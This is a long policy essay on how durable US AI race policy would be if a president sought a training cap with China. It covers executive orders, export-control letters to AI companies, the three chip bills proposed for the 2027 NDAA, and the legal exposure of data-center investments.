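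The November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent overseas shows how quickly the bureau can act. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the bureau now requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. An "interim final" rule binds companies immediately, but the agency can still take comments and revise it.

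Trump could withdraw the rule just as fast. If he wanted to offer Xi easier access to rented chips in return for limits on training, the bureau would only have to publish the change. This makes export controls useful in a negotiation, but gives Beijing a reason to doubt any promise about them, because the next president could restore the controls the same way.

### Why some orders last

Presidents leave many of their predecessors' orders in place even though they could revoke them. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower used survival analysis to estimate what made executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 more or less likely to be revoked over time. Political conditions mattered, both when a president signed an order and afterward. Ideology was one important factor, and orders were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president's views were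 far from those of the president who had signed them.

Executive Order 14110 fits this finding very well. NSM-25 fits less well because it lasted into the second year of a president who disliked much of Biden's AI policy, but Thrower studied orders rather than memoranda. Because she counted formal revocations, an order that officials had stopped following could still appear to be in force.

If her finding holds for the race policy, a change of party alone may not be enough to reverse it. A Democratic president who agreed with Trump about beating China would have little reason to revoke Executive Order 14179, except to replace its language. The directives would be most at risk under a president of either party who thought the race was a mistake.

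Presidents can make a policy last in other ways. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs distinguish formal from functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment changes the rules for making decisions, for example by requiring a larger majority to repeal a law. Functional entrenchment changes the politics instead. A government might adopt a policy that makes its allies richer or better organized, and those allies then defend the policy after the government leaves office.

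No president can formally entrench an executive order. But a president who speeds up permits for data centers, buys AI for the military and helps companies sell chips abroad also creates a group of people who would lose from a reversal. Levinson and Sachs's argument explains why revoking every document in the race policy could leave much of its support intact. They were not writing about AI, however, and their argument can't be used to predict how hard this group would fight.

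### A revocation does not stop a laboratory

A president who revoked Executive Order 14179, NSPM-11 and the AI Action Plan would stop encouraging the AI race but would gain no power to end it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep training new models, because no federal law requires a license to do so.

A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to restrict AI companies by executive order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, even during the Korean War, because he had neither. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* similarly argues that a mandatory licensing system for AI would need an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly block one without a plausible statutory basis.

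An agreement with China would not automatically bind American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not make an international obligation binding in domestic law when Congress had not done so. A president could therefore promise Xi a cap on AI training and have no clear way to enforce it at home.

Several existing powers could help, but each covers only part of the problem.

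| Source of power | Possible use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | License the export of models, or access to them by foreign nationals | Training by American staff inside the United States |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies report large training runs; perhaps direct scarce chips elsewhere | No clear power to forbid a training run |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Purely domestic work |
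| Federal contracts | Make limits on training a condition of doing business with the government | Companies willing to give up that business |
| A new statute | Set a cap, inspections and penalties | Requires Congress |

Contracts may be a stronger policy tool than they look. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that the government can turn a request into a requirement by writing it into its purchasing contracts. It can begin by favoring companies that comply and later exclude those that don't. The Energy Department already makes contractors pass its rules on "unbiased" AI down to their subcontractors, so the rules can reach companies that have never dealt with the department.

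Still, a limit on training would restrict a laboratory far more than a limit on the product an agency buys. A laboratory might decide that a better model was worth more than its federal contracts. It might also sue. Tillipman notes that a court temporarily blocked both the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic and the government-wide order to stop using its technology.

Free speech is another possible obstacle. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A cap on computing power might be easier to defend, since it would restrict how much computing a company does rather than what it may publish.

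### What happened in June 2026

The Trump administration used some of these powers within a few weeks. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told officials to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director would use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

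Trump made the arrangement voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, Tillipman reports, and the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology leaders. The loudest public complaint was that the review would slow American companies in the race with China. Trump signed the weaker version twelve days later. This is a small but direct example of the race argument making it politically harder for a president to limit AI, even though the limit was optional and unrelated to China.

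On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export of the models, including giving access to any foreign person, even one of its own employees. The law firm calls the step unprecedented.

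Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company it needs a license without first writing a general rule. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, he relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act about emerging and foundational technologies. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off access for all customers to be sure of complying.

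The department lifted the requirement on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. That gave courts little time to examine whether the letter was lawful.

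*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI soon limited a release at the government's request too. The company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. Both that paper and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describe a nominally voluntary system that works like licensing.

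These events show that a president can keep a finished American model off the market, at least for a few weeks and if the company chooses to comply, but not that a president can enforce a training cap. Export controls apply when technology reaches a foreign person, and a company can complete a training run without that happening. Anthropic could have kept training a larger model while the letter was in force, as long as foreign staff had no access to the controlled technology.

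The Export Control Reform Act lists fulfilling "declared international obligations" among its purposes, which would give a president a decent argument for requiring a license to export any model trained above a limit agreed with China. A company that could not sell its model abroad, or let its foreign engineers work on it, might well decide not to train it. But this pressure would be indirect, and Beijing would probably want something more reliable.

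The secrecy of the voluntary system would be a further difficulty, because a foreign government can't check American compliance with rules it can't read. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models it covered. The framework also does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not apply to the Chinese models that worry many officials most.

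### What a signature leaves in place

Contracts would outlast the documents. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. A president who revoked NSPM-11 would not cancel them by doing so. Officials would have to go through the agreements one at a time, and Tillipman told Breaking Defense that the same was true of putting the memorandum into effect. The government can usually end a contract "for convenience", without accusing the company of anything, but it then pays for work already done and some of the costs of stopping. (What it might owe to investors in data centers is a different question.)

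Most of these contracts could continue under a training cap, which would conflict only with promises to supply models larger than the cap allowed. An order to stop using a model can also be hard to carry out. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos while the administration was trying to remove the company from the government. The new memorandum lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year for such cases.

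Agency programs also continue until someone changes them. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, and Trump used NSPM-11 to give the mission national security work too. Revoking the memorandum would remove that instruction but leave the laboratories, staff and computers in place. If Congress has set aside money for a program, the president can't lawfully refuse to spend it simply because the policy has changed.

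Some programs become more binding over time. Tillipman cites FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, which began as White House guidance, became a requirement in practice for selling to agencies, and eventually became law. She expects the testing of frontier models to follow a similar path. Nguyen wants Congress to write major parts of NSPM-11 into the annual defense and intelligence bills.

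A president who favored restraint would welcome some of what remained. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements survived the change of president, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the renaming of the institute. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated them to fit the AI Action Plan and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then the renamed institute had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its results, but the testing continued.

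## When Congress writes export controls into law

Export controls on AI chips have changed so often because Congress left most of the decisions to the executive branch. If Congress orders officials to refuse every license for a certain class of chip, a president who wants to allow sales of those chips to China needs another act of Congress.

A president would have little legal ground for ignoring export controls that Congress has written into law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and in the 1952 steel case Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

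A president also needs more votes to repeal export controls than to block them. A president can block a bill with a veto that 34 senators will uphold, but repealing it once it is law takes a majority in the House and, because of the filibuster, usually 60 senators. A later Congress can still repeal the law by the ordinary procedure, so it is not entrenched in the strictest sense.

In December 2026, Congress was close to adding three bills of this kind to the NDAA for fiscal 2027.

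### What the three bills forbid

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) contains the most direct ban. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to deny every license to sell data center chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more to companies based in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The bureau used the same threshold in its January 2026 rule, so the ban would cover Blackwell chips but not the H200. For chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, the threshold drops to 4,800 or lower, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China that fell just under the old limit.

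This ban has no end date, although news reports usually describe it as a two-year ban. Officials cannot change what it covers until 24 months after the Commerce secretary gives Congress a document called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. Even then, they must find that the change would not harm national security, consult two committees 30 days ahead, update the strategy, and win a majority vote among the departments that review licenses. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Sen. Jim Banks reposted on his website, says that the version in the Senate's defense package shortened the waiting period to 18 months.

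Weaker chips such as the H200 would face a freeze of uncertain length. All existing licenses for them would end on the day the bill became law. Until 14 days after the strategy reached Congress, officials would have to reject new applications within one business day. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would depend on how quickly, if at all, a Commerce secretary wrote it. Neither the Senate text nor the version that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced in December 2025 gives the president a waiver.

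The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips, and exporters would have to notify the government if a chip was diverted or someone tampered with it (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). It would not ban any sales outright. The original 2025 Senate version, written by Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga offered a more cautious House version, which begins with a study of which tracking methods would be reliable (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

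The third bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), covers the machines that make chips. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate with another Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the minority leader. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to require licenses for key American-made machines going to China or another adversary, with "a policy of denying" such licenses. The department would also have to cut off listed Chinese chip plants from a much wider range of goods. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the list would include every plant run by Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory companies CXMT and YMTC.

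Allies that make such machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, would have the same 150 days to adopt matching controls. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to their machines, on the ground that they contain American parts or depend on American technology. Officials could delay that step once, for up to 90 days, and only for an ally already taking verifiable steps. The MATCH Act has no expiry date. The department could lift its controls on an ally's machines once that ally had equivalent controls, but the bill has no similar provision for American machines. Its "policy" of denial does leave officials slightly more room than the flat order in the AI OVERWATCH Act, because a policy can have exceptions.

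### How the 30-day review would work

Once the freeze ended, officials could again approve H200-class sales to China, but the bureau would have to send each application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving a license, including the number of chips, the buyer and any conditions. The Senate text extends the wait to 60 days for applications sent between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away.

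The bureau would also have to certify that the sale would not help China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, leave American buyers short of chips, or reduce the American lead over China in total installed computing power.

Under the Senate text of April, Congress would learn about a sale in advance but would get no special procedure for blocking it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) adds one. Within the 30 days, Congress could enact a joint resolution forbidding the sale, and special rules would bring it to a quick vote in both chambers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this process to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

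Supporters may not want to take the comparison with arms sales too far, because Congress has never stopped a sale by joint resolution. A president who wants the sale will veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto before the 30 days run out. In 1986 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against missile sales to Saudi Arabia, and in 2019 it failed to override three of Trump's vetoes on arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

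The certifications could matter more than the resolution. If a president offered China a very large number of H200s as part of an agreement, the bureau's head would have to certify that the sale would not erode the American lead in computing power. It would be much harder to certify that honestly for a sale big enough to change Beijing's mind about a training cap than for a small one.

### Where the bills stood in early December

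Congress had not passed the defense bill by December 5, 2026. The House approved its version in July. Senate Democrats voted that month against opening debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. By mid-October, only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

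Meanwhile, the three chip bills advanced through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for a single vote. All three were in it by July. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the version proposed in November included both the tracking requirement and a ban on selling the most powerful chips. At the time, Congress was preparing to question Nvidia's chief executive about China.

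The main holdout was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He first signaled his support on December 3, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed, and leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which partly cites Bloomberg. The leaders expected to release the text within days.

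By that account, the compromise bans Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers, a practice the Commerce Department had just restricted by regulation. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. Companies such as the Dutch machine maker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not be banned outright from doing so.

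In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. That is fairly modest for bills whose sponsors had reportedly won over every committee chair they needed. If this Congress doesn't pass the bills before it ends in January, they will die, and sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress where Democrats are in a stronger position.

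### The veto arithmetic

Congress can override a veto if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber vote for the bill again. The table compares five recent NDAA votes with that threshold. The first two are the votes that overrode Trump's veto at the end of his first term, and the other three are votes to pass the bill.

| Vote | For | Against | Two-thirds of those voting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
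| House override, December 2020 | 322 | 87 | 273 | +49 |
| Senate override, January 2021 | 81 | 13 | 63 | +18 |
| House, final bill, December 2025 | 312 | 112 | 283 | +29 |
| Senate, final bill, December 2025 | 77 | 20 | 65 | +12 |
| House, first version, July 2026 | 216 | 212 | 286 | −70 |

The July 2026 House vote is probably a poor guide to whether Congress could override a Trump veto of the bill, even though it fell far short of the two-thirds required. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes a vote largely along party lines, and the disagreement had little to do with chips. The House had added a voter eligibility bill, the SAVE America Act, to its version (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators usually have to drop such provisions to get the final bill through the Senate, which gives Democrats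 less reason to vote against it. The previous year's final bill passed both chambers with more than two-thirds of the vote (The Star, *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms*, 2025).

The best evidence of what happens when a president resists is from 2020, when Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defense bill. He had vetoed it partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Only 13 fewer House members voted for the override than had voted for the bill. But Trump had lost the election and had three weeks left in office. Members of his party might be less willing to defy a president who could still support primary challengers against them.

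Sponsors attach chip controls to the NDAA because a veto would also block the rest of the bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wanted more defense spending and money for the Iran war, so he would "have to sign" almost anything in the bill. A president who vetoed a separate chip bill would lose only the support of people who wanted it, but vetoing the NDAA would start a public fight over military pay and weapons.

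The annual defense bill could also help a president. A president who had reached an agreement with Beijing could ask allies in Congress to put an exception for it in the next bill, and members who disliked the exception would have to decide whether to vote against the whole bill.

### What a president could still agree to

None of the three bills would forbid a training cap, because they regulate exports and a cap would limit what American companies do at home. A president could sign all three and agree on a cap with Xi a month later. The bills would not make that cap harder to enforce on American companies.

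The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the policy politically harder to reverse, though. It would require a report, the Victory Strategy, that includes "a whole-of-government framework to win the artificial intelligence race" and an account of what would follow if China won. Trump's aim of winning the race would then appear in an act of Congress as well as in his own orders. The act would require only the report, and a Commerce secretary could satisfy it with a framework in which both countries stopped at a safe limit, but opponents of an agreement could still quote the statute.

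The bills would prevent the president from offering China advanced chips in exchange for limits on AI. Sebastian Mallaby has suggested that Washington consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact. Under the bills, doing so for Blackwell-class chips would be unlawful until officials could move the threshold. The president also could not promise relief from the MATCH Act's controls on chipmaking machines.

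Some senators want export controls written into law so that a president cannot easily bargain them away. At a September news conference covered by Roll Call, Schumer complained that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wanted Congress to set the policy by law so that it would not depend on talks with Beijing. Both were concerned with chip sales in general, not a training cap. Bargaining theory gives their position some support. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain from being unable to make concessions, because the other side stops pressing for them. The political scientist Robert Putnam applied a similar idea to diplomacy in 1988, arguing that a leader who can plausibly say the legislature would reject a deal may get a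 better one.

Applied to AI, the argument would be that Xi has no reason to hold out for Blackwell chips if he knows that no American president can sell them to him. He would also know that China will stay short of computing power for years, so a cap that holds American companies back might look attractive to him.

The argument against the bills also fits Putnam's theory, because he warned that a leader with too little room for agreement may get no deal at all. Schelling's negotiator wants to avoid making a concession, but a president who wants a cap may be willing to make one and find that Congress has already refused it. Industry groups have a broader diplomatic objection. In a letter quoted by Roll Call, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI, and other groups wrote that the Chip Security Act would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products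 and services cannot be trusted". The groups' members also have a great deal of money at stake.

Which side is right depends mostly on what Beijing wants. It has shown little interest in the H200. Nvidia reported that sales of the chip in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Yet *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese government objected strongly when senators moved to put the three bills in the defense package. Its complaint that such measures would disrupt the world's chip supply suggests that it would value looser controls on better chips, or on the machines to make its own.

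The bills would not stop a president seeking a training cap from offering China restraint by American companies. These companies have more computing power than Chinese ones, so a common limit would constrain them more, and Beijing might value that restraint as much as a shipment of chips. Losing the ability to offer chips would therefore make an agreement harder but would not rule it out. The loss would matter most if Chinese leaders saw a cap as a way to keep them in second place.

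Congress could avoid much of the problem by writing a conditional waiver, as it did in the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974. The amendment denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, but let the president waive the penalty to encourage freer emigration. Presidents used that waiver for China every year for about two decades. A similar clause could let a president lift the Blackwell ban after certifying that China had accepted limits on training that inspectors could check. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no such clause, and the MATCH Act's 90-day delay is for allies that need more time.

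The Chip Security Act might help inspectors verify a cap, since they would need to know where large numbers of chips are. But it applies only to exported chips, not to those in the U.S. data centers where American companies train most of their models. Chinese officials, who questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible back doors in the H20, would also be slow to trust an American tracking system.

### ZTE in 2018

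A president who dislikes a provision often has a better chance of removing it in private negotiations than by vetoing the bill. Trump did this in 2018 for ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. ZTE had pleaded guilty the year before to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and banned American companies for seven years from supplying it. ZTE depended on American parts, so it stopped most of its operations within weeks.

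Xi asked Trump for help. In May, Trump wrote on Twitter that they were working to get ZTE back into business, and in June the Commerce Department agreed to replace the ban with a $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow, and new management. Senators of both parties were furious. Cotton, Schumer and others added an amendment to the NDAA that would have restored the ban, and the Senate passed the whole bill 85 to 10.

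That was far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but Trump never had to use one. He lobbied Republican members while House and Senate negotiators were working out a common text, and the negotiators dropped the amendment. They kept a much weaker provision that stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, and Trump signed the bill in August. The same bill contained the Export Control Reform Act, which gave his officials and their successors most of the discretion that senators were trying to take back in 2026.

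Many of the 85 senators who voted for the defense bill would have done so with or without the ZTE amendment, and few were willing to hold up the bill over it, so the vote does not measure support for punishing ZTE. The GAIN AI Act, an earlier attempt to limit chip sales, also passed the Senate but was left out of the final NDAA in 2025. Until Congress releases a final text, agreement among committee chairs is only a good sign for the three chip bills.

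### The TikTok law

A president can also decline to enforce a provision that has become law. In April 2024 Biden signed an act that made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business by January 19, 2025. Companies that broke the law faced fines of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for an app with 170 million American users. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if he certified that a sale was well advanced and binding agreements were in place. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent two days before the deadline.

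On his first day back in office, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, though he had not made the certification the law required for an extension. Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores, but they restored it in February 2025 after the attorney general assured them that the government would not penalize them. Trump extended the order in April and June and twice more in September. A group of mostly American investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, a year after the deadline. Few people had grounds to sue, and no court made Trump enforce the law.

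A president could try something similar with the chip bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would become part of the Export Control Reform Act, and that law's exemption from ordinary court review would probably cover it. A company or campaign group that thought the bureau had approved a forbidden sale would struggle to get a judge to review the license. Officials could also miss the MATCH Act's deadlines, as agencies often do.

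Open defiance of the law would be riskier for Nvidia than it was for Apple. Exporting without a valid license can be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute sales that an earlier one had let go ahead. Nvidia's lawyers would have to decide how far to trust a president's word, and its directors might prefer to give up the sale.

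If a president stopped enforcing the ban, the next president could enforce it again, but chips that had already reached China would stay there. Non-enforcement could therefore allow a single large delivery in return for a Chinese concession, but it would be of little use for an agreement that required the United States to keep supplying chips for years.

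## Stargate and the money committed to data centers

The three chip bills deal with exports, but most of the money behind American AI is going into domestic data centers. A training cap would leave some of their capacity without the work its owners planned for it, and private companies would usually bear the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic owe money for the data centers to landlords, chipmakers and lenders, and the federal government does not appear to have guaranteed the debts.

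### What the $500 billion has become

In January 2025, Stargate intended to invest $500 billion. SoftBank was responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations, according to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump expected the investment to create 100,000 jobs.

By September 2025 the partners had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity, costing more than $400 billion over three years. (Builders measure AI data centers by their power supply, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) SoftBank (2025) expected them to secure the full $500 billion by the end of that year, though they could secure sites long before paying for them.

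In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new power, as much as the whole original Stargate plan. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own the campus and collect the rent. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant appears. Nvidia has good reason to do so, because the site is due to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips.

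Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's total computing commitments at $750 billion in September 2026, which presumably includes capacity outside Stargate.

Anthropic is not part of Stargate, but its commitments are larger and easier to examine, because it had to disclose them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. They came to about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported. The total needs some unpacking:

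- About $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).
- About $213.8 billion belongs to deals that either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions that must come first.
- A further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments lies outside the total, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) points out.

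Actual spending is far lower than the amounts promised. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would need more than 22 years to spend what it has promised. But Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the rate has been rising about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Suppliers also guarantee some of these debts. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a new company, funded by Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom absorbs the losses.

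Stargate has less capacity running than it has planned. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, two of eight buildings were running by autumn 2025. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Vantage Data Centers was still building Stargate Frontier, another Texas campus for OpenAI, in October 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the New Mexico site as under construction, with Oracle owning the chips and OpenAI using them. The Ohio campus should open its first 800 megawatts in 2028, and construction there should continue until 2032. A president who took office in January 2029 and wanted a training cap would therefore find some of the largest projects partly built.

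### What the federal government has put in

Washington's help for the industry matters more politically than legally. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers. A permit lets a company build a data center but doesn't guarantee how the company may use it later. Many of the permits come from the states, as with the gas plant for Stargate Frontier.

Data centers on federal land are tied more closely to the government. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department also owns much of the former uranium plant in Ohio where SB Energy is building, so part of that project may depend on a federal lease or transfer.

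The government has lent money to some of the industry's suppliers. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor's owner will sell the power to Microsoft under a 20-year contract. Microsoft would still have to pay the owner if a halt to AI development reduced its need for electricity, so taxpayers would probably get their money back.

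The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it would lose money on those shares if a reversal pushed down chip stocks. It has no known stake in Stargate.

Foreign governments also have money in the buildout. Japan promised in 2025 to invest $550 billion in American projects and share the profits with the United States in return for lower tariffs. In February 2026, Trump named one of the first projects, a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio that SB Energy would run. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in Stargate, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to match investment in its own data centers with investment in American ones. Neither government could easily sue over a training cap, and the United States has no investment treaty with Japan or the Emirates that would let SoftBank or MGX bring an arbitration claim. But a president who imposed a cap would still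 have to explain to two friendly governments why their investments were earning less than they expected.

OpenAI came close to asking for a stronger federal promise. In November 2025 its chief financial officer suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips, then withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. If a later administration gave such a guarantee, a president's decision to accept a training cap could directly cost the Treasury money.

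### When the government has to pay

Companies that lost money because of a training cap could sue the government for compensation, mainly by arguing that it had broken a contract or taken their property. Winning would bring them money but would not normally stop the policy.

The leading case on contracts is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s, federal regulators lacked the money to rescue failing savings banks, so they persuaded healthier ones to take them over. In return, they let the buyers count an accounting item called "supervisory goodwill" toward their legally required capital. Congress banned the practice in 1989, which left many of the banks short of the requirements. Regulators seized two of the three that brought this case. The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the government had to pay damages.

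Congress was free to change the banking rules, but the government lost because, as Justice David Souter read the contracts, regulators had promised to bear the cost if the rules changed. An AI company would have to show that the government had made it a similar promise. Trump made no such promise when he expressed support for Stargate at the White House, and the AI Action Plan doesn't contain one. A lease of federal land could be different if the Energy Department had agreed to compensate the tenant for new limits on computing. A president who expected to seek such limits would want officials to keep compensation clauses like that out of new leases.

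A more ordinary lease could still cost the government money. Two oil companies paid $156 million for the right to look for oil off North Carolina, and Congress then passed a law that delayed their plans. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered a refund because the new law broke the terms of their leases. If Congress stopped a tenant from building on federal land the tenant had already leased, the tenant could make a similar claim. The claim would be weaker if the tenant could finish the data center and only had to keep its training runs below a limit.

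The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government from liability when a law made for the whole public interferes with one of its own contracts. It is usually traced to *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). A merchant had bought silk from the Army, but the government's railroad administration then stopped carrying silk by freight, and the price had fallen by the time he received it. The Court refused to hold the government liable as a seller for what it had done as a regulator.

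A training cap on every American developer, adopted to reduce a danger to the public, would fit this defense well. Souter's opinion in *Winstar* denied the defense where a law had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own promises. The defense would therefore be weaker if officials wrote a cap that covered only a few federal contractors, or used it to get out of buying AI systems they no longer wanted. Only some of the justices joined Souter on these points, so lower courts can still disagree.

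Companies with no federal contract would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. Courts usually decide whether it does by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had refused to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The owners lost, partly because they could still run the station as before and earn a reasonable return.

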